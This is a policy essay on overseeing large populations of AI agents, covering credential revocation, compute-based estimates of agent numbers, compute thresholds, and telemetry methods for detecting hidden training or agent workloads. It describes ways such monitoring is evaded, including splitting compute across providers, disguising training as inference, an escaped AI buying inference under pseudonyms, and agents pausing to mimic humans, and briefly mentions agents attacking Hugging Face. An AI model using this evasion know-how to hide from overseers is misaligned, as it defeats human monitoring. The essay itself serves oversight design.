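The main weakness of enforcement by shops is that agents such as the reseller's 900 instances can use the ordinary website and pass for human customers. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on agents using false identities. Chan and colleagues mention tests that tell people from software as one defence, but warn that any such measure has to keep working as agents improve. Stricter tests also turn away more human customers.

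A better reply, I would expect most shops to find, is to attach conditions to actions instead of to agents.

The shop doesn't need to know whether a visitor is a person if it gives credit, or reserves stock without a deposit, only to customers it has identified. The reseller's instances can pass as 900 people, but they will have to pay 900 deposits to reserve stock. Prosopo similarly advises writing rules for parts of a website, such as an open catalogue and a restricted checkout, before considering types of visitor.

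For the riskiest actions, the shop or bank can require proof that a human is involved. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders a month, and 200 of them include a request for more than €2,000 of credit. If the shop checks only those 200, customers avoid the extra step on the other 98% of orders, and the shop holds far fewer identity documents. European payment rules similarly require banks to ask for two forms of proof, such as a password and a phone, for most online payments, but let them skip this for many payments below €30.

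Human verification also has gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could generate fake identity documents or steal real ones. A person can also pass the check and then let an agent continue the session. A confirmation on a phone already registered with the bank is harder to fake than a photo of a passport, but the person holding the phone may approve the request without reading it.

Enforcement by shops and banks should therefore work best where an action requires something hard to get in large numbers, such as a verified bank account or a good credit record. It does little about agents that only read public pages or post messages from free accounts.

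### How quickly a revocation takes effect

Suppose the furniture maker discovers at 15:00 that someone has taken over its purchasing agent, and the certifier revokes the certificate at once. How long the agent can continue depends on how shops find out:

| Method | What happens | Delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The shop regularly downloads a list of revoked certificates | Until the next download | The list can become very long |
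| Live status check | The shop asks the certifier about this certificate | Almost none, unless the shop reuses an earlier answer | The certifier learns where the agent shops |
| Short-lived credential | The issuer refuses to renew it | Until it expires | The agent has to renew it constantly |

If an agent takes *r* actions a second and a revocation takes *d* seconds to take effect, the agent can take up to *r* × *d* actions in the meantime. At one action a second, a shop that reuses a status answer for an hour allows up to 3,600 actions, and a five-minute access token allows up to 300. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, so a deployer whose key has leaked can only remove it from the key file and wait for shops to download the file again. The sample file in Meunier and Major's draft lets shops keep their copy for a day, which would allow up to 86,400 actions at the same rate.

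These are worst cases, since a revocation may come just before the shop's next check. A spending limit also caps the money at risk, but it doesn't stop the agent from copying customer records or sending thousands of messages.

Websites have moved towards short-lived certificates because revocation worked poorly. Browsers often accepted a certificate when the status server didn't answer, and live checks revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited. Let's Encrypt shut down its live status service in August 2025, partly for privacy, but kept its revocation lists. The maximum lifetime of a public web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

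This precedent shows that software can renew certificates on a huge scale, but 47 days would be far too long for a credential that lets an agent spend money. With five-minute tokens, the deployer's 6,000 instances would make 576,000 renewals over an eight-hour day, or about 20 a second. A server can handle that, but the purchasing manager can't approve a new token every five minutes. Her approval can last until 18:00 while software renews the tokens under it, provided the server checks before each renewal that she hasn't withdrawn her approval.

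Sub-agents can lengthen the delay. Suppose the purchasing agent received a five-minute token just before the revocation at 15:00. Shortly before 15:05, it obtains a new five-minute token for the runner sub-agent, which obtains another for a helper shortly before 15:10. The helper's token works until almost 15:15, so the delay grows from five minutes to about fifteen and the number of actions from 300 to about 900, even if only one of the three agents is active at a time.

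Requiring a child credential to expire no later than its parent prevents this, since all three tokens then stop working by 15:05. The drawback is that a sub-agent started at 15:04 needs a new token within a minute, and the purchasing agent's token has to be renewed first.

A shop can combine these methods. It might accept an hour-old certificate status from an agent that is reading the catalogue, but check with the certifier again before shipping €3,200 worth of runners on credit.

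### Stolen access tokens

Short lifetimes also limit what a thief can do with a copied access token, and tying the token to a private key limits it further. In a draft standard for programs that call one another, Salowey and Sheffer have the sender sign each request with that key. But a thief who controls the agent's machine can make the agent's own software sign for him, so someone has to notice the intrusion and revoke the token.

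Stealing the issuer's signing key is much worse, because the thief can then write tokens with any name and any expiry date, so five-minute lifetimes don't help. Services have to stop accepting the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it, and the issuer has to replace those tokens.

On 15 September 2026, NIST published its final guidelines on protecting tokens. They grew out of a December 2025 draft for US agencies and cloud companies, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). In the draft, NIST warned of weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

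Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source login system. He read the draft as recommending automatic replacement of signing keys and the ability to revoke individual tokens. KPMG suggested that organisations start early by listing their signing keys and reviewing which services each token is meant for, and noted that guidance specific to AI agents was still to come.

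An organisation can revoke one agent's access only if that agent has its own credential. If ten agents share a key and a thief steals it, the organisation has to stop all ten. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

### Wrongful revocation and appeals

Fast revocation can also stop the wrong agent quickly. A competitor might file a false complaint, or monitoring software might mistake a large seasonal order for fraud. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the deployer's 6,000 instances each day, it stops six honest agents daily. The furniture maker may then miss a delivery because its agent couldn't buy runners.

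Certifiers can reduce the damage by suspending a certificate before revoking it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a bank that temporarily freezes an account when it suspects fraud. They suggest pausing an agent's activity until the deployer has verified that the user approves, and letting users request human review of any decision to block their agent. This would help the furniture maker only if the certifier gave a reason, named someone to contact and answered within hours, since a three-week appeal would come too late for an order due on Friday.

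The furniture maker should be able to stop its own agent immediately and without giving a reason, because it bears the cost of a mistake. A shop that has had trouble with the agent can refuse its orders, but the certifier should require evidence from the shop before stopping the agent everywhere.

Revoking certificates can do too much harm even when the rules require it. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in its checks that affected about three million certificates, which it was supposed to revoke within days. It revoked around 1.7 million by the deadline and left more than a million in place to avoid breaking the websites that used them. Those certificates lasted at most 90 days, so the remaining risk was temporary. A certifier of agents could face the same choice if it found a fault in a test that thousands of agents had passed.

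### When the status service is down

If the certifier's server doesn't answer, the shop can refuse the order or accept it without knowing the certificate's current status. Accepting lets purchases continue, but an attacker with a revoked certificate can then get an order through by blocking the shop's connection to the certifier. Refusing prevents this, but one failed server can then stop purchases at every shop that depends on it, which gives extortionists a reason to attack the server.

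Meunier and Major have a sensible rule for key files. If a shop downloads the deployer's current file and a key is missing, the shop must stop accepting that key. If the download fails, the shop must keep using its earlier copy, because otherwise an outage at the deployer would disable all the deployer's agents at once. They also recommend that shops wait no more than five minutes before retrying a failed download.

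A shop could apply a similar rule to certificates by setting a maximum age for the status answers it accepts for each kind of action. During an outage, it might accept an answer up to a day old for a €50 order paid in advance, but only up to five minutes old for a €3,200 order on credit. Once the answer is older than that, the larger order waits or goes to a person.

Short-lived credentials spare the shop a status check, but they make the agent depend on the issuer staying online. A website that renews a 90-day certificate a month early has a month to deal with an outage, while an agent that renews a five-minute token halfway through has to stop if the issuer is down for more than two and a half minutes.

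## Estimating how many agents a given amount of compute can run

Even agents that never present a certificate, like the reseller's 900 instances, need hardware. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, so it can estimate how many agents the customer could be running. The estimate depends heavily on which model the agents use and how much text each one keeps in memory.

As an example, a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in servers, or nodes, of eight. The H100 dates from 2022 and has 80 GB of memory. The customer runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A dense model uses every parameter for every text token.

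### The arithmetic limit

For each text token, the model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a sum. That makes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them can perform 10¹⁸. In practice chips often wait for data, so suppose they reach 10 to 30% of that peak, a share known as utilisation (*u*). If each agent processes 50 text tokens a second, then

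number of agents = *u* × 10¹⁸ / (140 × 10⁹ × 50).

This comes to about 14,000 agents at 10% utilisation and 43,000 at 30%.

The two-operations rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a typical model of this size, with 80 layers and 64 attention heads of dimension 128, each new token takes about 2.6 million attention operations per earlier token. An agent with 10,000 tokens of context (the text it is working with) needs 19% more computation than the rule gives. With 100,000 tokens, it needs almost three times the rule's figure, which lowers the range to between 5,000 and 15,000 agents.

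### The memory limit

So that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for every new token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. Many models save space by sharing these lists among attention heads. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

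A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 GB. A node has 640 GB of memory, and the model's parameters fill 140 GB of it. The remaining 500 GB has room for 15 agents, so the customer's 125 nodes can hold about 1,900. If each agent has only 10,000 tokens of context, the nodes can hold about 19,000.

Requiring a minimum speed for each agent lowers these numbers a little. To produce one token, a node has to read all 140 GB of parameters, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Doing this for one agent at a time would leave the chips' arithmetic units almost idle, so operators use batching. The node reads the parameters once and produces a token for each of many agents, but it also has to read every agent's own keys and values. When the memory is full, reading everything takes about 24 milliseconds, so no agent gets more than 42 tokens a second. If the customer wants 50 tokens a second for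 each agent, the node can run only about 1,500 agents with long contexts or 15,000 with short ones.

### Caching, waiting and more efficient models

Several common techniques raise the memory limit. For example, if all the agents work from the same 80,000-token parts catalogue and each has 20,000 tokens of its own, each node can store the catalogue's keys and values once for all its agents.

Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for tools. If an agent writes for 20 seconds and then waits 40 seconds for a shop's website, the chips could do the arithmetic for three times as many agents. But the waiting agents' keys and values still take up space in the chips' memory unless the operator moves them to the node's ordinary memory, which is called offloading. Moving 33 GB there takes well under a second if all eight chips share the work. If the operator deleted the keys and values instead, the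 model would have to process all 100,000 tokens again when the website responded.

The operator can also store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, usually with little loss of quality, or choose a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so it needs roughly half as many operations per token as the 70-billion-parameter model. All 671 billion must still fit in memory, which requires two nodes even at 8 bits. DeepSeek-V3 offsets this memory use by compressing its keys and values to about 70 kilobytes per token.

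| Set-up on 1,000 chips | Agents that fit in memory |
|---|---|
| Dense model, 10,000 tokens of context | 19,000 |
| Dense model, 100,000 tokens | 1,900 |
| The same, with 8-bit parameters, keys and values | 4,200 |
| The same at 16 bits, with 80,000 of the tokens shared | 9,000 |
| The same at 16 bits, with two thirds of the agents waiting and offloaded | 5,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100,000 tokens | 5,300 |

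An operator can combine these techniques, but the chips' arithmetic speed may then limit the number of agents. With the shared catalogue, for example, 9,000 agents fit in memory, but at 10% utilisation the chips can do the arithmetic for only about 5,000.

### Measured speeds and reported populations

Benchmarks suggest that the assumed utilisation is reasonable. In the 2024 rounds of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, nodes of eight H100s produced more than 20,000 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, which has the same number of layers and key-value heads as the model in the example. That is about 18% of the chips' peak speed for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 125 nodes would produce 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 agents at 50 each. But the benchmark uses short texts and doesn't require each user to receive 50 tokens a second, so throughput with real agents would be lower.

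OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how around 10,000 concurrent agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. If the number of agents stayed the same and they wrote all those tokens, each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second on average, fairly close to the assumed 50. This figure leaves out the text that the agents read, which also takes computation.

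Anthropic has reported even more agents, with about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds.

If these agents had used the dense model from the example, OpenAI's 10,000 agents would have needed about 530 chips with short contexts and 5,300 with long ones. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have needed between 1,600 and 16,000 chips. The companies' own models are probably much larger, so the real chip counts may be well outside these ranges.

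Much smaller groups can also do important or harmful things. OpenAI says that nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. With long contexts, 100 agents fit on 56 of the example's chips, and the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face would fit on fewer than 400. The reseller could run his 900 short-context instances on 48 chips, so a cloud company looking for customers with thousands of chips would never notice him.

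### What an agent costs per hour

Since 2025, H100s have commonly rented for between $2 and $4 an hour, depending on the supplier and the contract. At $3, the customer's 1,000 chips cost $3,000 an hour, or about $1.60 per agent if 1,900 agents share them and $0.16 if 19,000 do. At the same rate, the reseller would pay about $144 an hour for his 48 chips.

Agents that use the most capable models cost far more. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. At the same price, the fluid proof would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour. OpenAI used a newer internal model and hasn't published its costs, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that its executives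 put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The blog Gaugr reports that a group of Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours and roughly $18,000 of compute on a research problem, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

So $10,000 could pay for about 440 agent-hours at Gaugr's figure, or more than 60,000 with the dense model and short contexts. A customer's bill alone is a very poor guide to how many agents the customer is running.

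### What "large-scale" should count

A government that wants to hear about large deployments has to choose a unit, and each one has drawbacks:

| Unit | Who usually has the figure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Deployer | People disagree about what counts as one agent |
| Text tokens | Whoever runs the model | A token takes far less computation on a small model than on a large one |
| Chip-hours | Compute provider | One chip can run very different numbers of agents |
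| Spending | Compute provider and customer | Prices and discounts change |
| Actions | Deployer, and each service for its own part | Reading a web page and moving money both count as one action |

The number of agents, which seems the obvious measure, depends on what counts as one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system. By that definition, the furniture maker's purchasing agent and its two sub-agents are one unit, although they are three instances. OpenAI's 10,000 coordinating agents might also be one unit, which would be an odd result for a rule about large populations. Size may matter in its own right, since in Crawley and Tanaka's toy model a large group of collaborating rogue agents can keep growing where a small group would die out. They don't intend the model to make precise predictions,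 so a government can't use it to choose a number.

Text tokens are a better measure of how much work the agents do. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a human, and found that the human time was a useful predictor of the compute required. It has tested this only on cyber and software tasks, where results varied a lot. The number of tokens needed may also fall as models improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many AI companies already charge by the token to account for inference compute. A company that only rents out machines usually doesn't count tokens.

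Actions are closest to what people worry about, because an agent affects others by sending messages, placing orders or running code. Anthropic can count its agents' actions because its monitor checks each one before it takes effect, but a cloud company usually can't.

Chip-hours are probably the most practical unit for a first threshold, because compute providers already record them for billing. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-hours in a week, with other chips converted according to their speed and memory. That equals about 600 H100s running continuously, which could run about 1,100 agents with long contexts or 11,000 with short ones. The provider would have to ask the customer whether its agents use long or short contexts.

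### Objections to a compute threshold

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research gives four arguments that limits on inference compute aren't enough to control advanced agents. He is mainly concerned with agents that could cause human extinction.

He points out that researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The relationship depends on the task, the model and how the model searches for an answer, so no one can pick an amount of inference compute below which an agent is safe. This is a strong objection to a ban that applies above a certain amount of compute. It matters less for a threshold meant to find large deployments, because 10,000 weak agents can still overwhelm a shop or flood a website with messages.

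He also objects that several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. Even if each stays below a limit, the chance that one of their agents finds a harmful shortcut grows with the number of agents. A threshold for finding large deployments has a similar weakness, because one party can deliberately split its agents among several cloud companies. If the reseller needed 1,000 chips, he could rent 250 from each of four companies, and each would see only a quarter of the total.

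Osogami also argues that it is unclear what counts as one run of a model, since an agent can store its results and another agent can use them later. A threshold on chip-hours per week doesn't require defining a run. But it doesn't count computation from earlier weeks, so an agent that starts from a stored plan may appear to use little compute even though producing the plan took a lot.

Agents that keep learning make it harder to separate inference from training. An agent might search at length for a good series of steps, then train its model to perform the whole series at once. Afterwards it can do the same work with much less computation. A record of the customer's total chip-hours, including training, is then more useful than a record of inference alone, but it still can't show what the agent has learned.

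Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. If there is good evidence that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions are very safe, regulators could allow *T*. A developer would tell the regulator what actions its agent can take, how many it may take without a human and what evidence supports that limit. When several agents work together, their actions would count as one connected structure. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and he admits his approach can't stop malicious people from evading the rules.

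The limit on actions would do little to stop the reseller, because each of his 900 instances could reserve some hinges in a few actions, well within the limit. A regulator could count all their actions together only after finding out that the same person controlled them, which the shop couldn't do.

A compute threshold is easier to defend if, when a customer crosses it, the provider only asks what the customer is running. A mistake would then take some of an honest customer's time and privacy, whereas cutting off every customer above 100,000 H100-hours could shut down a hospital's software. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that a jump in inference compute, together with a warning from software that detects dangerous content, could justify looking at selected logs if the provider can do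 so without violating privacy. They would exempt a verified customer whose use fits its legitimate business. They also say that no one has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

### How falling costs erode a threshold

Suppose a government sets its threshold at 1,000 H100s because they can run about 1,900 agents with long contexts. If better chips and software double the number of agents per unit of rated computing power every year, the same threshold will allow about 15,000 agents after three years. Someone who wants only 1,900 will need just an eighth of the original computing power. In general, if the number doubles every *d* years, a threshold that starts at *C*₀ has to fall to

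*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

after *t* years to keep catching deployments of the same size.

A threshold in dollars erodes in the same way, and faster if rental prices also fall.

Some of the decline can come suddenly, when a smaller model catches up with a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computation for each answer. By the two-operations rule, moving from a 70-billion-parameter dense model to a 4-billion one cuts the computation per token by about 94%. The overall saving is smaller if the small model has to write many more tokens to get the same result.

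Each agent may also come to need more compute. In the example, raising the context from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens cut the number of agents by nine tenths. If agents routinely work with longer contexts, a threshold chosen for today's agents could start catching quite small groups. A government would therefore have to measure the change instead of lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule. Each year it could test how many chips 1,900 agents need for a reference task, using a reference context length and the most efficient models available to the public.

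Even a well-adjusted threshold can flag an ordinary business that has grown. The furniture maker's deployer has 6,000 instances. If they all run at once with short contexts, they need about 320 chips, well below the threshold of 1,000. Suppose that two years later the deployer has ten times as many customers and each chip can run four times as many agents. It then needs about 800 chips, but the threshold has fallen to 250, so the deployer has to answer questions about an ordinary purchasing service. For a similar reason, Goemans and colleagues doubt that compute use alone will reveal misuse, since the amount misuse requires may not be exceptional now and may become less so.

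## Measuring compute use and recognising agent workloads

To apply a compute threshold, someone has to measure how much compute a customer uses and work out whether agents are using it. Who can do this depends on where the model runs. The reseller who wants to corner the supply of hinges could pay an AI company for access to its model through an API, which lets his software send requests to the model. He could also run a downloaded model on chips he rents from a cloud company or buys himself. If he used the API, the AI company would process all the text his agents read and write. If he rented chips, the cloud company would know how many he had and how heavily he was using them. If he owned the chips, neither company would have any of this information.

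### A company that serves a model through an API

AI companies count text tokens because they bill for them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic returns a record with every answer of how many text tokens the model read, wrote, reused from earlier requests and used for reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have similar records. AI companies also see tool calls. To place an order, the purchasing agent's model writes a structured message with the tool's name and inputs, which passes through the API even if the tool runs elsewhere. Companies can also trace each request through its account to a customer.

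OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep no content at all. The log of the order may be gone by the time the hinge shop's 30-day invoice goes unpaid.

It also takes some work to tell which requests belong to the same agent. *SMetric* (2026) describes a commercial coding-agent service that runs on clusters of thousands of chips. Its requests carry no session identifier, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards, and they kept the requests only as hashes. This can work because each request in a session usually repeats the text of the one before. Two requests with the same opening therefore probably belong together, and software can compare hashes of the openings without anyone reading the text.

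Microsoft's records are more convenient. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that, for several Microsoft 365 services, the company logs the time of each model call, the model's name, and the number of text tokens in the input, cache and output. Microsoft can log all of this without storing what the user wrote.

A customer can still spread agents over several accounts or AI companies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers how outsiders might notice an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, says such a system could buy inference from several companies under pseudonyms. It recommends watching for odd patterns of API requests and unusual bills, but says this depends on access to the right data.

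### A cloud company that rents out chips

A cloud company normally can't read its customers' code or data, but it records a good deal about their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) draws on interviews with six compute providers and on the privacy policies of large and small ones to list what they have:

| Record | What it reveals about agents | How the customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
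| Chip-hours | The most computation the agents could have done | Rent from several companies |
| Power, and traffic between machines | How busy the machines are, and which ones work together | Add useless work, or change how the software runs |
| Activity of chips and their memory | Whether the job resembles inference | The same, usually at some cost in speed |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the machines contact many outside services | Run the agents' tools on other machines |

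Companies already collect chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing and maintenance. Only some collect detailed chip activity, although the tools for it exist.

From chip-hours, the cloud company can calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer has done. If *N* chips with a peak speed of *P* operations a second run for *t* seconds, the limit is *N* × *P* × *t*. For 1,000 H100s running for a week, this is

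1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

If the chips' counters show that they ran at 20% of their peak, the estimate falls to about 1.2 × 10²³. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this method "compute accounting". It works even if the cloud company doesn't know what the job was, but converting the result into a number of agents requires the assumptions about models and context length discussed earlier. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, also base their scheme on chip-hours, but they designed it to find companies that train advanced models and excluded inference.

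Internet traffic looks like the most promising sign of agents, since an agent that visits forty shops has to contact forty websites. It is harder to interpret when the model and the agent's tools run in different places, as they often do. If the reseller rents chips for the model from one cloud company and runs the shopping software on a cheap server at another, the first company sees only encrypted messages to and from that server. The second sees the visits to shops but almost no computation, so either company could easily mistake him for an ordinary customer.

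### An owner of private hardware

Running agents on one's own machines is not suspicious in itself. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), by researchers at IBM and Red Hat, describes how an organisation can set up an in-house service for its own agents, which the researchers did with large sparse models on H100 and H200 chips. The owner of such a service can measure everything an AI company or a cloud company can, but outsiders know only what the owner chooses to tell them or what they can observe from outside the facility.

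That is mainly electricity and heat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But electricity use and heat don't distinguish AI from other computing, such as climate simulation, and small deployments don't stand out. The reseller's 48 chips would draw about 34 kW at full power, before cooling, about as much as three electric cars on 11 kW chargers.

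### Telling inference from training and other computing

Software can recognise training without seeing the code or data because training and inference use a chip differently. In inference, data only passes forward through the model. A training step also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update of the parameters. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power use dips.

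Policy papers often cite an early result from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, classifiers trained on the dataset distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Ansari's hardware paper describes the same result as 95% accuracy at identifying AI training, which is a different task, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence that classifiers can separate training from inference that well. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high if every error means a report to a regulator.

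The best evidence on recognising training comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). They collected nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from the counters built into Nvidia chips. Their data covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

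They then tried to fool the classifier with twenty families of disguise, invented over five rounds, such as slowing the chip down, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training with large amounts of inference. For each family, they trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the one left out. It was right 95.2% of the time on average, excluding attacks by someone who had studied its inner workings. Against those attacks, it caught between 43% and 87% of the training.

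This classifier is of limited use for finding agents because it only separates training from everything else, including inference, video rendering, scientific simulation and idle chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) treats inference as a separate category. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Using only the power signal, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not used to train it.

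An outside probe also prevents whoever controls the machine from reporting false readings, as they can with built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would belong to the auditor, and the machine's owner could falsify its readings only by changing what the chip does. In their tests, disguising training as inference made training 28 to 69% slower. The most successful disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model and hide the updates among long stretches of inference. A classifier that wasn't trained on examples of this disguise caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But somebody has to enter the building to attach the probe, and probably keep watch over it. The results also come from one chip running each job in a continuous loop, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, whereas a real service runs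 larger models on many chips under changing load.

In both experiments, someone was trying to hide the training of a model. Someone hiding a large group of agents would instead try to make inference look like training or some other kind of computing. Neither experiment tested this, so their results on disguised workloads don't apply to hidden agents.

A classifier that is 97% accurate can still produce mostly false positives when the workload it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 customers run large-scale inference, and the classifier correctly labels 97% of both these customers and the rest. It would flag 97 of the 100, but also 297 of the other 9,900, so about three quarters of the flagged customers would not be running large-scale inference. The company can shorten the list by looking only at customers who use many chips, which it knows from their bills.

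### Telling agents from chat and batch jobs

None of these experiments includes agents as a category, so they don't show whether anyone can distinguish agent workloads from other inference, such as serving a chatbot or running a batch job that summarises a million documents overnight.

Researchers disagree on how sharply agentic systems differ from chat. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes them as different in kind. The Microsoft 365 researchers call a service agentic if one user request can start a long loop of model and tool calls without human input, and treat this as a matter of degree. Their view suits detection better, because the same assistant may answer one question directly and take forty steps to answer the next.

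Several studies of real traffic suggest what to look for. The most useful, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers two weeks on an agent platform with more than 10,000 chips at the Chinese company Ant Group. Its sample contains 11.7 million requests to models.

**Long sessions.** Session length is a reasonable way to find heavy use but a bad way to count agents, because many agent sessions are short. On Ant Group's platform, half of the sessions had no more than two requests to a model, and only 5% had more than 76. A rule that flagged this top 5% would catch about 56% of the requests but miss nearly all agent sessions. Coding agents can have long sessions. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, people made more than nine requests per session on average, and the agent took about eight steps to deal with each one. Length can also mean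 either the number of turns or the size of the context. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), which is based on the coding agent Claude Code, found some tasks that took many turns and others that built up a large context in few.

**Timing of requests.** A person has to read an answer before replying, while an agent can continue as soon as its tool returns a result. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites a median gap of nearly zero between an agent's requests, compared with two to five seconds in human chat. In Ant Group's data, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds in an automatic tool loop and 17 seconds when a user's message came between them. These ranges overlap, since a tenth of the automatic steps took over 51 seconds. A long series of quick replies is therefore much stronger evidence of an agent than a single one. If a person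 replied within eight seconds a quarter of the time, independently each time, the chance of twenty such replies in a row would be 0.25²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Quick requests don't distinguish agents from batch jobs, however. *Human-Less LLM Serving* describes agent traffic as closer to batch processing than to chat. Growing context is a better sign, because each step of an agent normally repeats everything so far and adds the latest tool result. In *TraceLab*, more than 99% of the steps that followed a tool call had a longer input than the step before, and the average increase was over 1,700 text tokens. A job that summarises a million separate documents shouldn't show this pattern. An AI company could therefore look for sessions that grow steadily and continue too quickly for a person to be typing. This seems to me the most promising test for agents, but these studies describe traffic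 that the operators already knew came from agents, and they don't report how often such a test would be wrong.

**Round-the-clock activity.** Zheng and colleagues found that 36% of agent tasks started automatically, and these were spread fairly evenly over the day. Users started the rest, in a pattern that followed working hours. Sessions with only user-started tasks produced most of the heaviest use, so a search for machines that are active around the clock would miss many busy agents.

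Power readings make this worse. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the chips still drew 80% as much power as during the day. The comparison is approximate because the requests come from a sample and the power readings from the whole cluster. To a cloud company relying on power readings, the customer would seem busy day and night, and the company would learn very little about how many agents were working.

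Regular timing may help a little in recognising agent workloads. Among the automatic tasks that recurred, 88% belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour, but ordinary scheduled software also repeats that often.

**Parallel copies.** On Ant Group's platform, only 0.225% of the pairs of requests that branched from the same point in a workflow overlapped in time, so looking for bursts of simultaneous requests could miss groups of sub-agents. An AI company could instead count how many sessions begin with the same instructions. The 900 copies of the reseller's agent would probably share theirs, but the purchasing agents of the deployer's 2,000 honest customers probably would too, so a high count alone wouldn't identify the reseller.

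An AI company can see session length, growing context and shared instructions, but a cloud company mostly can't. With batching, a chip's power use also reflects a mixture of users, some chatting and others running agents. Agents also leave few traces while they wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which examined 24 hours of traffic from three deployed applications, found that sessions spent far more time idle than working while the system kept their data. But a chip with full memory and little to do isn't necessarily holding data for waiting agents, because popular software for serving models reserves most of the chip's memory when it starts, whether or not anyone is using it.

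Some methods measure inference in more detail. Rahman and Tajdari mention a system called WAVE that distinguished families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. But the detailed measurements it needs add 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, and no commercial service could run WAVE continuously.

Hiding agents would probably also cost less than hiding training. The reseller pays for API use by the token, so pausing an agent adds no charge. He could have each agent pause for 80 seconds between steps, which would make it look more like a person reading, and run about ten times as many agents to get the same work done in the same time. The AI company might notice the extra simultaneous sessions if he used one account, but he already knows how to open 900 accounts and could spread the sessions across them.

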